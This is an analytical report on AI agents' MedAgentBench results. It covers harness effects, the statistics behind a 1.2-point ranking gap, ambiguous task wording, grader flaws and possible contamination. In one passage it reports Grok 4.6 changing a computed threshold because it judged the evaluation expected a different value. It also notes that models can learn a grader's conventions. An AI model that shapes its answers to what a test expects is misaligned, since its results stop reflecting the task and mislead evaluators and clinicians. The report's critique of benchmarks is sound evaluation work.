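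The two scores may also come from different numbers of runs, versions of the grader and limits on how many records a search could return. Any of these could easily produce a gap of two points, or about six tasks.

### Skills, rules and fixed workflows

In 2026 several groups tried other ways to improve an agent without retraining its model. Their baseline scores are often far below 90%, partly because they used small models or plain harnesses, but the studies are useful here because each compares the same model with and without the added method.

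*Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) used models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. A larger model reviewed every step of an agent's practice runs and wrote a general rule, without names or numbers from the case. During a later task, the harness searched for past tasks with similar requests, then for the most similar step within them, and showed the agent the matching rule. On all 300 tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B improved from 48.66% to 71.33%, and its invalid actions fell from 14.7% of tasks to none.

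Removing specific details seems to matter. Yang and colleagues also tried A-Mem, an existing memory method that stores and retrieves the text of past attempts. It cut the average score of their three models from 41.22% to 30.44%. They argue that the agents retrieved memories that shared words with the current task but came from a different kind of task.

*GRASP* tests changes to an agent's instructions before accepting them. After each batch of practice tasks, a model proposes changes to a short library of written instructions, called skills. The software then reruns the agent on up to 36 earlier tasks, ideally half failures and half successes. It accepts a change only if the fixes outnumber the new failures and the agent fails no more of the earlier successes than it did before. With this method, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. When the authors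 turned the test off and accepted a single proposed change after each batch, it scored 40.1%, so the untested changes did not improve its score.

Both models also improved on categories of task they had never practised. gpt-oss-120b rose from 8.7% to 56.3%, and GPT-4.1 from 0.3% to 27.2%. Compared with the categories they had practised, gpt-oss-120b gained almost as much, while GPT-4.1 gained 27 points instead of 39. Both models' final scores were still far lower than on the practised categories.

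A third approach is to take decisions away from the model. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems built on DeepSeek-V3.1 with the same tools. In one, the model chose each step, and it completed 69% of the tasks. In the other, a programmer wrote the sequence of steps in advance, and the code called the model only for particular parts. That system completed 87% at almost the same cost, about 64 cents per 100 tasks. MedAgentBench suits this approach unusually well because its tasks follow ten templates that a programmer can prepare for. Clinicians' requests in a real hospital would be much less predictable.

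| Model | Simpler harness | Richer harness | Addition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 54.2% | 71.4% | Tested skills | *GRASP* |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47.7% | 70.0% | Tested skills | *GRASP* |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.5% | 84.9% | Tested skills | *GRASP* |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 45.1% | 85.4% | Tested skills | *GRASP* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.6% | 88.8% | Tested skills | *GRASP* |
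| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.66% | 71.33% | Rules for each step | Yang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69% | 87% | Fixed workflow | Kumar and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.0% | 98.0% | Memory of failures | Chen and colleagues |

The studies used different subsets of tasks and different baselines, so scores are comparable only within a row. The harness raised scores by between 17 and 48 points in every row except the last, where the agent could gain at most nine points.

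### Better models with plain tools

By early 2026, a model could pass 90% without a harness built for the benchmark. In January, Anthropic promoted a MedAgentBench score of 92.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 (Buntz, 2026, *At JPM, Anthropic touts life-saving AI*). According to Anthropic's *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* (2026), the model ran with a large allowance for reasoning and with native tool use. Native tool use means the model calls tools in a structured form its maker has trained it to produce, instead of writing requests as plain text.

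A broader comparison came in July from the company Actava AI. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Cura 1T*, who are a different team from the one behind v2, describe a harness with just three native tools, for reading, writing and finishing. It has no calculator and no memory. It keeps the limit of eight rounds, but an unreadable request no longer ends the run. They report these scores for general models:

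| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% |

All four are well above the best result of early 2025. Native tools explain some of the difference, since they prevent the kind of error that greatly lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score. They are a less convincing explanation for the Claude models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 could already produce valid requests in the old text format. It completed all the easiest tasks and failed mainly on tasks with several steps. Later Claude models are probably better at those.

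Grok 4.6's 95.9% fits this trend, as does Grok 4.5's score of about 93.4%, which is almost level with Claude Opus 4.8's. The August result looks like another step in the steady improvement of general models rather than a breakthrough in medicine.

Targeted training can raise scores further. Chen, Qi and colleagues started with Kimi K2.6, which often chose the right action but sent a faulty order. In one referral task, it marked the request as routine when the grader required the code for an immediate one. They trained the model on artificial examples of the same kinds of order for other patients. Its score rose from 84.7% to 94.3% after one round of training and to 96.7% after a second. A correction to the harness then raised it to 97.3%, which is higher than Grok's score and predates it.

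The team kept the benchmark's tasks out of the training data but used its scores to decide which versions of the model to keep. The 97.3% therefore shows what training aimed at this test can achieve. The released version, Cura 1T, also had to do well on other medical tests. It scored 94.0% on MedAgentBench, one task more than Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen and colleagues passed 90% by improving the harness around GPT-4.1. At about the same time or soon after, model developers passed it with newer models and fairly plain tools. Better harnesses and newer models often remove the same errors, so their gains overlap. For example, a newer model may plan its steps and check conditions unprompted, while an older one needs instructions to do so. Because of this overlap, nobody can attribute a fixed number of points in the rise from 70% to models and the rest to harnesses.

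A list of reported scores can be misleading if it leaves out the harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 45.1% of the test tasks in the plain setup of *GRASP*, no more than the much older GPT-4.1, while GPT-5.5 completed 89.4% in Actava AI's harness. One model generation is very unlikely to account for 44 points. The harness and the low reasoning effort that *GRASP* used for GPT-5.4 must explain much of the gap.

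### Results after August 2026

The most informative later study is *MedicalRSI*, from November, which measures the effects of training and of the harness within one system. Its scores are not comparable with Grok's because it used 32 types of task: the ten original ones, the ten from v2 and twelve new ones.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, both to carry out tasks and to read its own failures and write a short procedure for that type of task. They rewarded the model for each procedure according to how much it improved the model's results. The untrained model completed 36.9% of the tasks. After training, it completed 65.0% without the written procedures and 85.1% with them. On six types of task that it had not trained on, its score rose from 20.0% to 66.1%.

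The small model's procedures also helped much stronger models. They raised the score of GPT-6.1 Sol, which is newer than either of the leading models in the August evaluation, by 16.8 points and that of Claude Sonnet 5 by 23.7 points. The small model wrote the procedures after seeing which attempts at the test tasks had failed, which could have given it an unfair advantage. However, when the researchers used only training tasks for this step, no method's overall score changed by more than 1.2 points. So even recent frontier models still fail many tasks of this kind because they lack local instructions.

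Extra support can also lower scores. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) added a healthcare-specific harness to eight agents in three simulated healthcare settings. The agents completed more tasks in 19 of the 24 combinations of agent and setting, but GPT-5.4's success rate on a test of hospital administration fell from 26.7% to 10.5%, although it completed more of the intermediate steps.

A harness can change how models rank because it doesn't help them all equally. Without skills, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best of the five models in *GRASP* and gpt-oss-120b was the worst. With skills, gpt-oss-120b came first and Gemini fell to fourth, 17 points behind. Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored too close to 100% for a swing that large, but a much smaller one would reverse their order.

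## Is the 1.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol a real difference?

Grok 4.6's lead of 1.2 percentage points amounts to 3.6 of MedAgentBench's 300 tasks. A lead that small could easily arise by chance, even if the evaluator tested both models under identical conditions. The scores slightly favor Grok but do not establish that it is better at this kind of work.

### How many runs lie behind the scores

Grok 4.6's 95.9% suggests an average of at least three runs, because one or two runs of 300 tasks can't produce a score that rounds to 95.9%. Three runs would mean 863 correct out of 900. Sol's 94.7% fits either one run or three (852 out of 900). Grok 4.5's score, about 93.4% by subtraction, also suggests more than one run, because 841 correct out of 900 gives 93.4%, while the closest scores from a single run are 93.3% and 93.7%.

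The simplest explanation is that the evaluator ran each model three times and Grok 4.6 succeeded on 11 more of the 900 attempts than Sol did. This is inferred from how the scores round, because iXBT didn't say how many runs there were. Larger numbers of runs would also fit the scores, and so would a single run on part of the test, for example if Grok 4.6 got 163 of 170 tasks right and Sol got 161.

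### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set that its developers could have written. A model's score is then an estimate of its success rate on the larger set, and the standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true rate. When each task is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. For a single run of each model:

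- Grok 4.6: √(0.959 × 0.041 ÷ 300) = 0.0114, or 1.1 points
- GPT-5.6 Sol: √(0.947 × 0.053 ÷ 300) = 0.0129, or 1.3 points

If the models had faced separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.14² + 1.29²), or 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval would be 1.2 ± 1.96 × 1.7, or −2.2 to +4.6 points. The scores are therefore compatible with anything from a two-point lead for Sol to a lead of over four points for Grok.

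*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Messing's work covers variation from prompts and AI judges, among other sources. MedAgentBench uses a fixed program as its grader instead of an AI judge, so its standard error probably needs a smaller correction, but the choice of prompt still matters.

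### Both models faced the same tasks

The calculation above overstates the uncertainty in the gap in one respect. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so when both models take the same test, an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and affects the gap less. Miller recommends comparing models task by task for this reason.

McNemar's test does this for results that are either right or wrong. It ignores the tasks that both models passed or both failed and counts only those on which they differed. If the models are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability that equally good models would split these tasks at least as unevenly as these two did, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

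Nobody has published the task-level results that the test needs, but the scores imply that Grok failed 12 tasks and Sol failed 16, rounded to whole tasks. The p-value depends on how many tasks both models failed.

| Both failed | Only Sol failed | Only Grok failed | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 7 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 | 0.57 |

The first row is the best possible case for Grok, in which it passed every task Sol passed and four more. If each of those four tasks were equally likely to favour either model, the probability of all four favouring Grok would be 1 in 16, and the same for Sol, giving a total of 0.125. To get below 0.05, Grok would have needed to pass every task Sol passed and six more, a lead of two points.

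In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. Applying this rule to MedAgentBench, which doesn't require task-level results, gives a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, so Grok's lead is about one standard error. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about a third of the time. By this rule and Miller's sample-size formula, an evaluator running each model once per task would need about 2,400 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.2 points.

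Grok's first place among "all competitors" needs an even stricter standard. The more models an evaluator compares, the more likely one is to come first by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that ranking claims require comparing the models' results question by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs, so the simplest correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0033. The number of models in the August evaluation is unknown.

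### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

Chance enters a score in two ways. A model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, which Wang calls prediction noise. The benchmark's developers might also have picked tasks that happen to suit one model, which Wang calls data noise. With K runs of n tasks, the two combine as follows:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ K) ÷ n

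More runs reduce only the run-to-run variation. With enough runs, an evaluator could establish which model does better on these 300 tasks, but not which would do better on a different set of 300.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs. They tested three models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, running each combination ten times on 500 programming problems. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove this variation, because the software that runs a model still produces tiny numerical differences. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) were identical. The wording then differed slightly, the model searched for a file differently, and only one run solved the problem.

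At the median variation they observed, an evaluator would need 36 runs of each agent to detect a true one-point improvement. MedAgentBench should need fewer because its tasks are short, which leaves less room for runs to diverge, and because scores near 96% cannot vary as much as scores near 50%. If attempts at different tasks are independent, the standard deviation between runs is at most 1.1 points for Grok and 1.3 for Sol. By the same method, 17 runs of each model would be enough to detect a true 1.2-point difference on these tasks, and fewer would be enough if most tasks almost always have the same result.

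Three runs are well short of that, but they help. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, Wang found that data noise was typically less than half as large as prediction noise. If it were exactly half as large on MedAgentBench, three runs of each model would cut the standard error of the difference from 1.2 to about 0.8 points. Grok's lead would then be about 1.5 standard errors, still below 1.96. It would reach 1.96 only if it held up over 14 runs of each model.

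Three attempts at one task share its difficulty, so three runs should not be treated as 900 separate tasks. Even treating them that way would give an interval of −0.7 to +3.2 points for the lead, which includes zero.

The comparison is weaker if the evaluator ran Sol only once. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), even a low p-value from a test on two single runs cannot show that the systems themselves differ, because the test describes only those runs.

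### What "stable" would have to mean

Whether Grok's reported stability extends to individual tasks depends on its pass^k, for which iXBT gave no figure. If a model passes a task in c of m runs, its pass^k on that task is the probability that k of those runs, picked at random, were all successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the c successful runs, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of all m runs. The benchmark's pass^k is the average over all tasks. A task passed in two of three runs contributes 2/3 to pass@1, 1/3 to pass^2 and 0 to pass^3.

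A 95.9% overall score could come from an agent that always fails the same 4.1% of tasks or from one that has a 4.1% chance of failing each task.

| Measure | Always fails the same tasks | Can fail any task |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| pass^3 | 95.9% | 88.2% |
| pass^10 | 95.9% | 65.8% |
| Standard deviation of the score between runs | 0 | 1.1 points |

The two agents would be very different for a hospital, which could keep the first away from the work it always gets wrong but could not predict the second's errors. Someone who saw only the overall scores would probably call both agents stable.

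A real coding agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues showed the same pattern. It averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points, but its pass^5 was 49.1%. To support a claim of stability, the evaluator would have to publish the number of runs, the spread of the overall scores and pass^k for each model.

### Ten templates are not 300 independent tests

The calculations so far assume that the 300 tasks are independent, but a model tends to pass or fail the 30 variants of each template together, as GPT-4.1 did when it had a memory.

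Miller gives a formula for standard errors that accounts for such groups, which statisticians call clusters. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages and so resembles MedAgentBench's design, it was 1.9 times as large.

The size of the correction depends on how strongly results within a template correlate. Nobody has published this figure for Grok or Sol, so take 0.1 purely for illustration, on a scale where 0 means that variants are unrelated and 1 means that they always share the same result. With 30 variants per template, the variance grows by a factor of

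1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.9

and the 300 tasks carry as much information as 300 ÷ 3.9, or about 77 independent ones. The unpaired interval for Grok's lead would widen to between −5.5 and +7.9 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the equivalent number of tasks would be 31, and with a correlation of 1 it would be ten.

Whether to apply this correction depends on the claim. If a hospital wants to know which model would handle these same ten request templates better for other patients like those in the benchmark, only the patients vary, and the ordinary standard errors are reasonable. The correction matters for claims that extend to new kinds of request, such as "Grok is better at working with medical records", because the benchmark samples only ten kinds.

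If we compare the models by template instead of by task, and Grok and Sol tie on some templates, Grok would have to win at least six of the others and lose none to reach a p-value below 0.05. That is unlikely, because Grok failed only 12 tasks and Sol only 16, and some templates are easy enough for both models to complete in full. The whole lead could come from a single template on which the two models handled an instruction differently.

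### Thinking effort, harness and evaluator

These intervals account only for chance. They assume that both models ran under the same conditions, but iXBT's report doesn't state the thinking effort, the harness or the evaluator.

The two scores may come from different test conditions. SpaceXAI's launch announcement for Grok 4.6 compares it at high effort with Sol at maximum effort, and uses competitors' best self-reported or public results. If the MedAgentBench ranking was compiled the same way, a different group could have produced Sol's 94.7% with a different harness. That would also weaken the case for pairing the results by task, since the gap on each task would partly reflect the setup.

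The direction of any bias is unknown. The lead may understate Grok's ability if Grok ran at high effort and Sol at maximum, or it may be due to the settings if Grok's were more generous. Harness changes have moved MedAgentBench scores by 17 points or more in weaker setups, so a shift of one or two points near the top would not be surprising.

Scores can shift considerably even when the evaluator is named. In July, Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* reported a score of 34.2% for Grok 4.5 on APEX-Agents, the test of long professional tasks. The Grok 4.6 model card, which also credits Mercor, reports 47.1% for the same model. Sol's score rose from about 38% in July, calculated from Mercor's figures for token use, to 56.7% in the card. Because both scores rose so much, a change in the test or its settings is a more likely cause than chance. Neither document explains the increases, and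 Grok 4.5's is more than ten times the MedAgentBench lead.

Mercor prints a margin of error beside another of Grok 4.5's scores, 51.2% ± 6.0 on a software engineering test. A similar margin beside the MedAgentBench scores would have shown that the top two were too close to rank.

### The best case for the ranking

The evaluator ran both models repeatedly on the same tasks, which reduces the error in the comparison, but probably not enough to establish that the 1.2-point lead is real, as the calculations above show. Grok 4.6's improvement on Grok 4.5 may suggest that its high score is not due to chance, but it does not reduce that error.

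The gain over Grok 4.5 is better supported than the lead over Sol. It is 2.5 points, or 7.5 tasks, which is roughly two standard errors by Wang's rule, and it is consistent with the five-point rise that Artificial Analysis measured on its general index. Part of the gain may come from longer reasoning. LatchBio's *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model* reports that Grok 4.6 reasoned five to eight times as much as its predecessor on biology tasks. Grok 4.6 also has an effort setting above "high", the highest available for Grok 4.5, which could contribute to the gain. On the circuit design test EEBench, Grok 4.6's best score is 9.1 points above Grok 4.5's, and the extra setting accounts for 7.0 of those points.

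Even if Grok 4.6's gain over its predecessor is real, it doesn't show whether Grok 4.6 is better than Sol. On the Artificial Analysis index, Grok 4.6 improved on its predecessor but only matched a competitor.

Results on other benchmarks make a small lead for Grok plausible. In SpaceXAI's launch table, nine tests have scores for both models, and Grok is ahead on six, level on one and behind on two. But the company chose those tests, and Sol leads by 7.1 points on DeepSWE and 8.6 on Terminal-Bench, so neither model is consistently better across agentic work.

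If you start with no view either way, the MedAgentBench scores make it between 76% and 93% likely that Grok is the better model on tasks like these. The 76% comes from treating the results as unpaired single runs. The 93% assumes paired results, three runs of each model and the noise levels from the MATH500 illustration. Both figures also assume that the models were tested under equal conditions. If Grok gained even one point from a different effort setting or harness, that would account for most of the 1.2-point lead.

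## Do the remaining failures lie with the models or with the test?

Grok 4.6 failed roughly 12 tasks per run. Each task template has 30 variants, so one misunderstood instruction could account for all of these failures, but they could also be unrelated slips. iXBT gave no breakdown of the errors and no one else appears to have published one, so the likely causes have to be inferred from the benchmark's design and from how other models have failed on it.

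A recorded failure can be the test's fault rather than the agent's. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts failures into genuine ones, which a human grader would also reject; false negatives, where the checker rejected a task the agent had done; broken tasks, which the agent had no way to complete; and unclear cases. MedAgentBench has known examples of genuine failures and false negatives. It also has two templates whose instructions can reasonably be read in more than one way.

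### The potassium instruction

The potassium task first tells the agent to order replacement potassium if the patient's level is low. The next sentence begins, "Also pair this order with a morning serum potassium level". Under the grader's rules, "this order" means the replacement dose, so a patient with a normal level should get no test. But the second sentence doesn't repeat the "if". Chen and colleagues print reasoning in which their GPT-4.1 agent planned to give potassium only if the level was low but to order the blood test either way. If the level was normal, an agent following that plan would correctly withhold the drug but fail the task for ordering an unnecessary blood test.

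The grader's reading is better, because "this order" refers to nothing if the agent has ordered no potassium. Still, Chen and colleagues concede that a person might misunderstand the sentence too. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the error differently, as ordering replacement potassium whatever the level, which would be a dangerous mistake that ambiguous wording couldn't excuse. The printed reasoning supports their description of it as a misunderstanding.

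Only three of the 300 tasks call for a medication order, so in at least 27 of the 30 potassium tasks the patient needs no dose. A model that always ordered the follow-up test would fail all 27 and score at most 91.0%. Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 all scored higher, so none of them can have read the instruction that way every time. GPT-5.5, which scored 89.4%, could have. Grok could still have read it that way some of the time. If it did so in 40% of those 27 tasks, it would lose about 11, nearly its whole shortfall.

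### The HbA1c instruction

The instructions for the HbA1c task are to order a new test if the last result is more than a year old. They don't cover patients with no result on file, for whom the grader's expected answer is −1, along with a new order. Chen and colleagues' agent sometimes placed the order for these patients and sometimes didn't.

A doctor who wants the test repeated after a year presumably also wants it for someone who has never had one, so the grader's answer fits the purpose of the request. But an agent that doesn't order the test is following the wording, since a missing result has no date and cannot be over a year old. Chen and colleagues also told their agent to take no action unless all the stated preconditions for it were met, and to ask the user no clarifying questions, so an agent that obeyed both rules could easily fail.

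It is unclear how many of the 30 patients lack a result. If 12 did, a model that always withheld the order would fail the same 12 tasks in every run. That would match both Grok's score and the stable results that iXBT reported, but so would many other patterns of failure.

GPT-4.1 passed every task in both categories once its memory contained notes on earlier failures. Clearer instructions, such as "order a new test if there is no result or the last one is over a year old", could help any model do the same. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) takes this approach to coding tasks. Where a test rejected valid solutions because the task description omitted something, the researchers fixed the description and kept the test. No corrected edition of MedAgentBench's original 300 tasks appears to have been published.

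MedAgentBench doesn't test the handling of ambiguity fairly, because it accepts only one of two sensible readings and gives no credit for asking which was meant. One could still defend including ambiguous tasks in a benchmark, since real requests are ambiguous and a good assistant works out what the doctor meant. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark for building data pipelines, deliberately keeps its ambiguous descriptions.

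### Search limits and other technical causes

An agent can also fail because it receives less of the record than the grader does. Chen and colleagues limited the agent to 200 search results, while the grader's limit was 5,000. If a patient has 350 glucose readings and the server doesn't list the newest first, the latest reading may be among the 150 that the agent never receives. The agent then fails because the grader has a later reading, even if the agent correctly reported the newest one it had.

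This problem should affect some tests much more than others. A hospital patient whose glucose is checked four times a day reaches 200 readings in 50 days, whereas HbA1c tests are usually months apart. An agent can avoid the problem if its tools let it search by date, so the fault lies partly with the harness and partly with a careless search. In a hospital, the failure would matter whatever its cause, because the doctor would get an old result.

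The agent with memory failed only about six tasks in total, so the limit cannot have caused more failures than that. Four of the six must have been in the magnesium replacement and glucose averaging categories, because the agent passed all the other tasks that need three or more tool calls. Both categories depend on finding results from the past 24 hours, so missing records would do harm, but a model could also make its own mistakes with dates and arithmetic. It is unknown whether Grok's evaluator set any such limit.

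Strict formatting rules can also cause right answers to be marked wrong. Warner and colleagues found that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. For multiple-choice questions, they wrote a more tolerant grader that accepts the letter, the text of the answer or both. MedAgentBench's grader could similarly treat the text "10" as the number 10.

Faulty test settings may also cause some failures. When Chen, Qi and colleagues corrected their configuration and restored the intended prompt, their specially trained model completed 292 tasks correctly, up from 290. The setup may therefore have caused two of the original ten failures, though a change that small could also be chance.

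### Mistakes that belong to the model

Other failures on MedAgentBench are unrelated to ambiguous wording. *ART* (2026) analysed agents' errors on tasks that involve retrieving, averaging and comparing results. Some agents reported that a patient had no recent potassium level when the record contained one. Others picked the wrong value because they sorted the results badly or confused the dates, or they got averages or thresholds wrong. However, the analysis assumes that the benchmark's answers are correct, and the incomplete searches it suspects in some cases could equally result from a limit on records. It also appeared seven months before Grok 4.6.

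LatchBio's analysis of biology tasks gives the closest look at Grok 4.6's own errors. It found that the model tended to reach a defensible answer and then abandon it after more reasoning. On one task it calculated a threshold of about 800 and declared the task finished, but then changed the threshold to 200 and finally to 100, on the grounds that the evaluation expected 100. MedAgentBench's tasks are shorter and require less judgement, so this tendency probably does less harm there. But an agent cannot take back an order it has already sent, and when an instruction is ambiguous, a guess about what the grader expects could be right or wrong.

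Many failures occur because the model was missing a local rule, which puts them between a lack of ability and a bad test. In *GRASP*, on task categories set aside as a separate check, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort completed 1.7% of tasks without added instructions and 80.6% with a short set of written rules learned from other categories. A model that couldn't do the work would not improve that much from a few pages of text. Moll and colleagues caution that their benchmarks measure reliability in following procedures, not clinical correctness.

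Grok's 12 failures most likely come from a mixture of model errors and problems with the test. The two ambiguous templates are the best single candidates because they make up a fifth of the test and are known to have caused a capable model to fail. The evidence doesn't show how many failures come from each source.

### How flawed tasks set a ceiling

Tasks with wrong or disputable expected answers keep even a perfect agent below 100%. Let e be the share of such tasks, and m the share of them on which the agent happens to give the answer the grader expects. An agent that handles every sound task correctly then scores

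1 − e × (1 − m)

If 5% of the tasks were flawed, an agent that got every sound task right and matched the grader on a fifth of the flawed ones would score 1 − 0.05 × 0.8, or 96%, almost exactly Grok's score. The 5% is invented, since no one has audited MedAgentBench's answers, but it would amount to only 15 tasks, half of one template.

Flawed tasks also make up a growing share of the failures as models improve. Suppose that six tasks are flawed and every model fails them:

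| Score | Failed tasks | Share of failures due to the flawed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 7% |
| 91.0% | 27 | 22% |
| 95.9% | 12 | 50% |
| 98.0% | 6 | 100% |

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, had a similar problem. Its developers had removed tasks whose tests might reject valid solutions. According to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, a later OpenAI audit still found such tests in most of the remaining tasks that models often failed.

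Few of MedAgentBench's tasks seem impossible. If BloodGPT's reported 100% is accurate, every task has an answer the grader accepts. In *MedicalRSI*, a small model that learned from procedures based on its own failures solved all but 3% of its training tasks within eight attempts at each. It saw only whether it had passed and, if not, a partial score, never the reference answers or the grader's checks.

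The expected answers may be wrong even if an agent can reach them. A system can learn to order the HbA1c test for untested patients simply because the grader passes runs that include the order. Above a certain score, further gains may therefore reflect familiarity with the grader more than skill with medical records. MedAgentBench's fixed program cannot correct poor reference answers. Warner and colleagues met the reverse problem with AI judges, some of which had enough medical knowledge to do so.

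### Saturation

MedAgentBench is close to saturation. Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 all scored between 93.4% and 95.9%, a difference of fewer than eight tasks.

Halving Grok's failures from 12 to six would be a major gain for a hospital, but the benchmark might not detect it. If a successor passed six of the tasks Grok failed and failed none that Grok passed, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.03, just under the 0.05 threshold. If it passed seven of them but failed one that Grok passed, it would have the same score but a p-value of 0.07.

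This problem is worse when scores are close to 100%. If half of Grok's 12 failures came from flawed tasks, a successor could fix only the other six, and it would have to fix all six without making any new errors to register as an improvement.

### Could Grok 4.6 have seen the test?

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 partly on publicly available data, and MedAgentBench's tasks and code have been public since January 2025, a year before Grok 4.6's pretraining cutoff of January 2026. The model's supplemental training used data generated as late as June 2026. The v2 paper, which has a 2025 copyright date and explains how both ambiguous instructions were meant to be read, may have been available too.

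A model could memorise answers to particular tasks from this material, although the grader's code need not list them because it looks up the correct values on the record server as it runs. Learning the benchmark's conventions would be easier and more useful, because there are only ten templates and a model that knew how each is meant to be read could apply that reading to any patient.

Developers can also teach those conventions without using any test items, as Chen, Qi and colleagues did with their artificial orders. Searching the training data for copied test questions would not detect this. There is no sign that SpaceXAI did anything similar for MedAgentBench.

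Given the dates, Grok 4.6's training data quite likely included some text about the benchmark, but there is no public evidence that this raised its score. Other developers had access to the same material, so contamination casts more doubt on the high scores in general than on the order of the models. SpaceXAI does consider contamination elsewhere, and its model card gives resistance to it as the reason for choosing the coding test DeepSWE.

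Several experiments could provide evidence:

| Experiment | Result that would suggest contamination |
|---|---|
| Ask for a patient's result without access to the record | The model gives the correct value |
| Combine the same patients and templates in new ways | The score falls |
| Change the potassium dosing rule in the prompt | The model applies the old rule |
| State that every patient needs the follow-up potassium test | The model still omits it for normal levels |

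The second experiment would take little work. The tasks cover 98 patients and 10 templates, which gives 980 possible pairs, and the benchmark uses at most 300 of them. With 300 new pairs, a fall from 95.9% to 90.9% would be about 2.5 standard errors, which would be convincing, but a fall of two points couldn't be distinguished from chance.

Testing with new patients would expose memorised answers but not learned conventions, because the conventions would still work. The last two experiments therefore change the correct action. A model that follows the prompt would adapt, while one that relied on the published version would make a recognisable error.

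Another check is to test Grok 4.6 on new tasks. The 300 that Chen and colleagues added are now also public, but *MedicalRSI* added twelve more task types in November 2026, after Grok 4.6's training data cutoff. A low score on them could mean that they are harder, so an evaluator would also need to test models that had not seen the original benchmark and compare how far each model's score fell.

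## How do leading models do on harder tests of medical record work?

On three harder tests from 2026, the best models completed far fewer tasks than the more than 95% they complete on MedAgentBench: 28.0% on χ-Bench, 46.3% on PhysicianBench and 57.3% on HealthAgentBench. A fourth test, Synthetic Hospital, scores parts of answers instead of completed tasks, and the best models on it also fall well short of full marks. Nobody appears to have published a score for Grok 4.6 on any of the four. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 34.7% of the tasks on HealthAgentBench.

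### Whole consultations instead of single orders

Two members of the MedAgentBench team, Kameron Black and Jonathan Chen, also worked on *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, May 2026), a Stanford test of longer medical tasks. *PhysicianBench* describes most of MedAgentBench's tasks as "single-step atomic operations", such as retrieving one laboratory value or placing one order. Its own 100 tasks come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question and the specialist reads the patient's record and replies with advice. The tasks cover 21 specialties, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed them.

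An agent can make up to 100 rounds of tool calls, compared with eight in MedAgentBench. It can read clinical notes and search existing orders for tests and referrals, neither of which is possible in MedAgentBench. Most tasks also require a written document, such as a management plan.

Unlike in MedAgentBench, the orders enter the record. Each task runs on a fresh server that holds one patient's data. The harness sends the agent's POST requests to that server, and the grader later searches it for the new orders. If the server rejects a request, the agent sees the error and can try again.

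Each task has several checkpoints, and the agent must pass all of them to complete the task. There are 670 checkpoints across all tasks. Code checks the orders. For calculated values, such as a risk score, an AI model extracts the number from the agent's text and code compares it with the correct answer. An AI judge grades clinical reasoning and documents against a rubric.

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues ran twelve models three times each in the same simple harness. The table gives seven of them.

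| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18.0% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18.0% | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6.0% | 35.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 5.0% | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3.0% | 30.4 |
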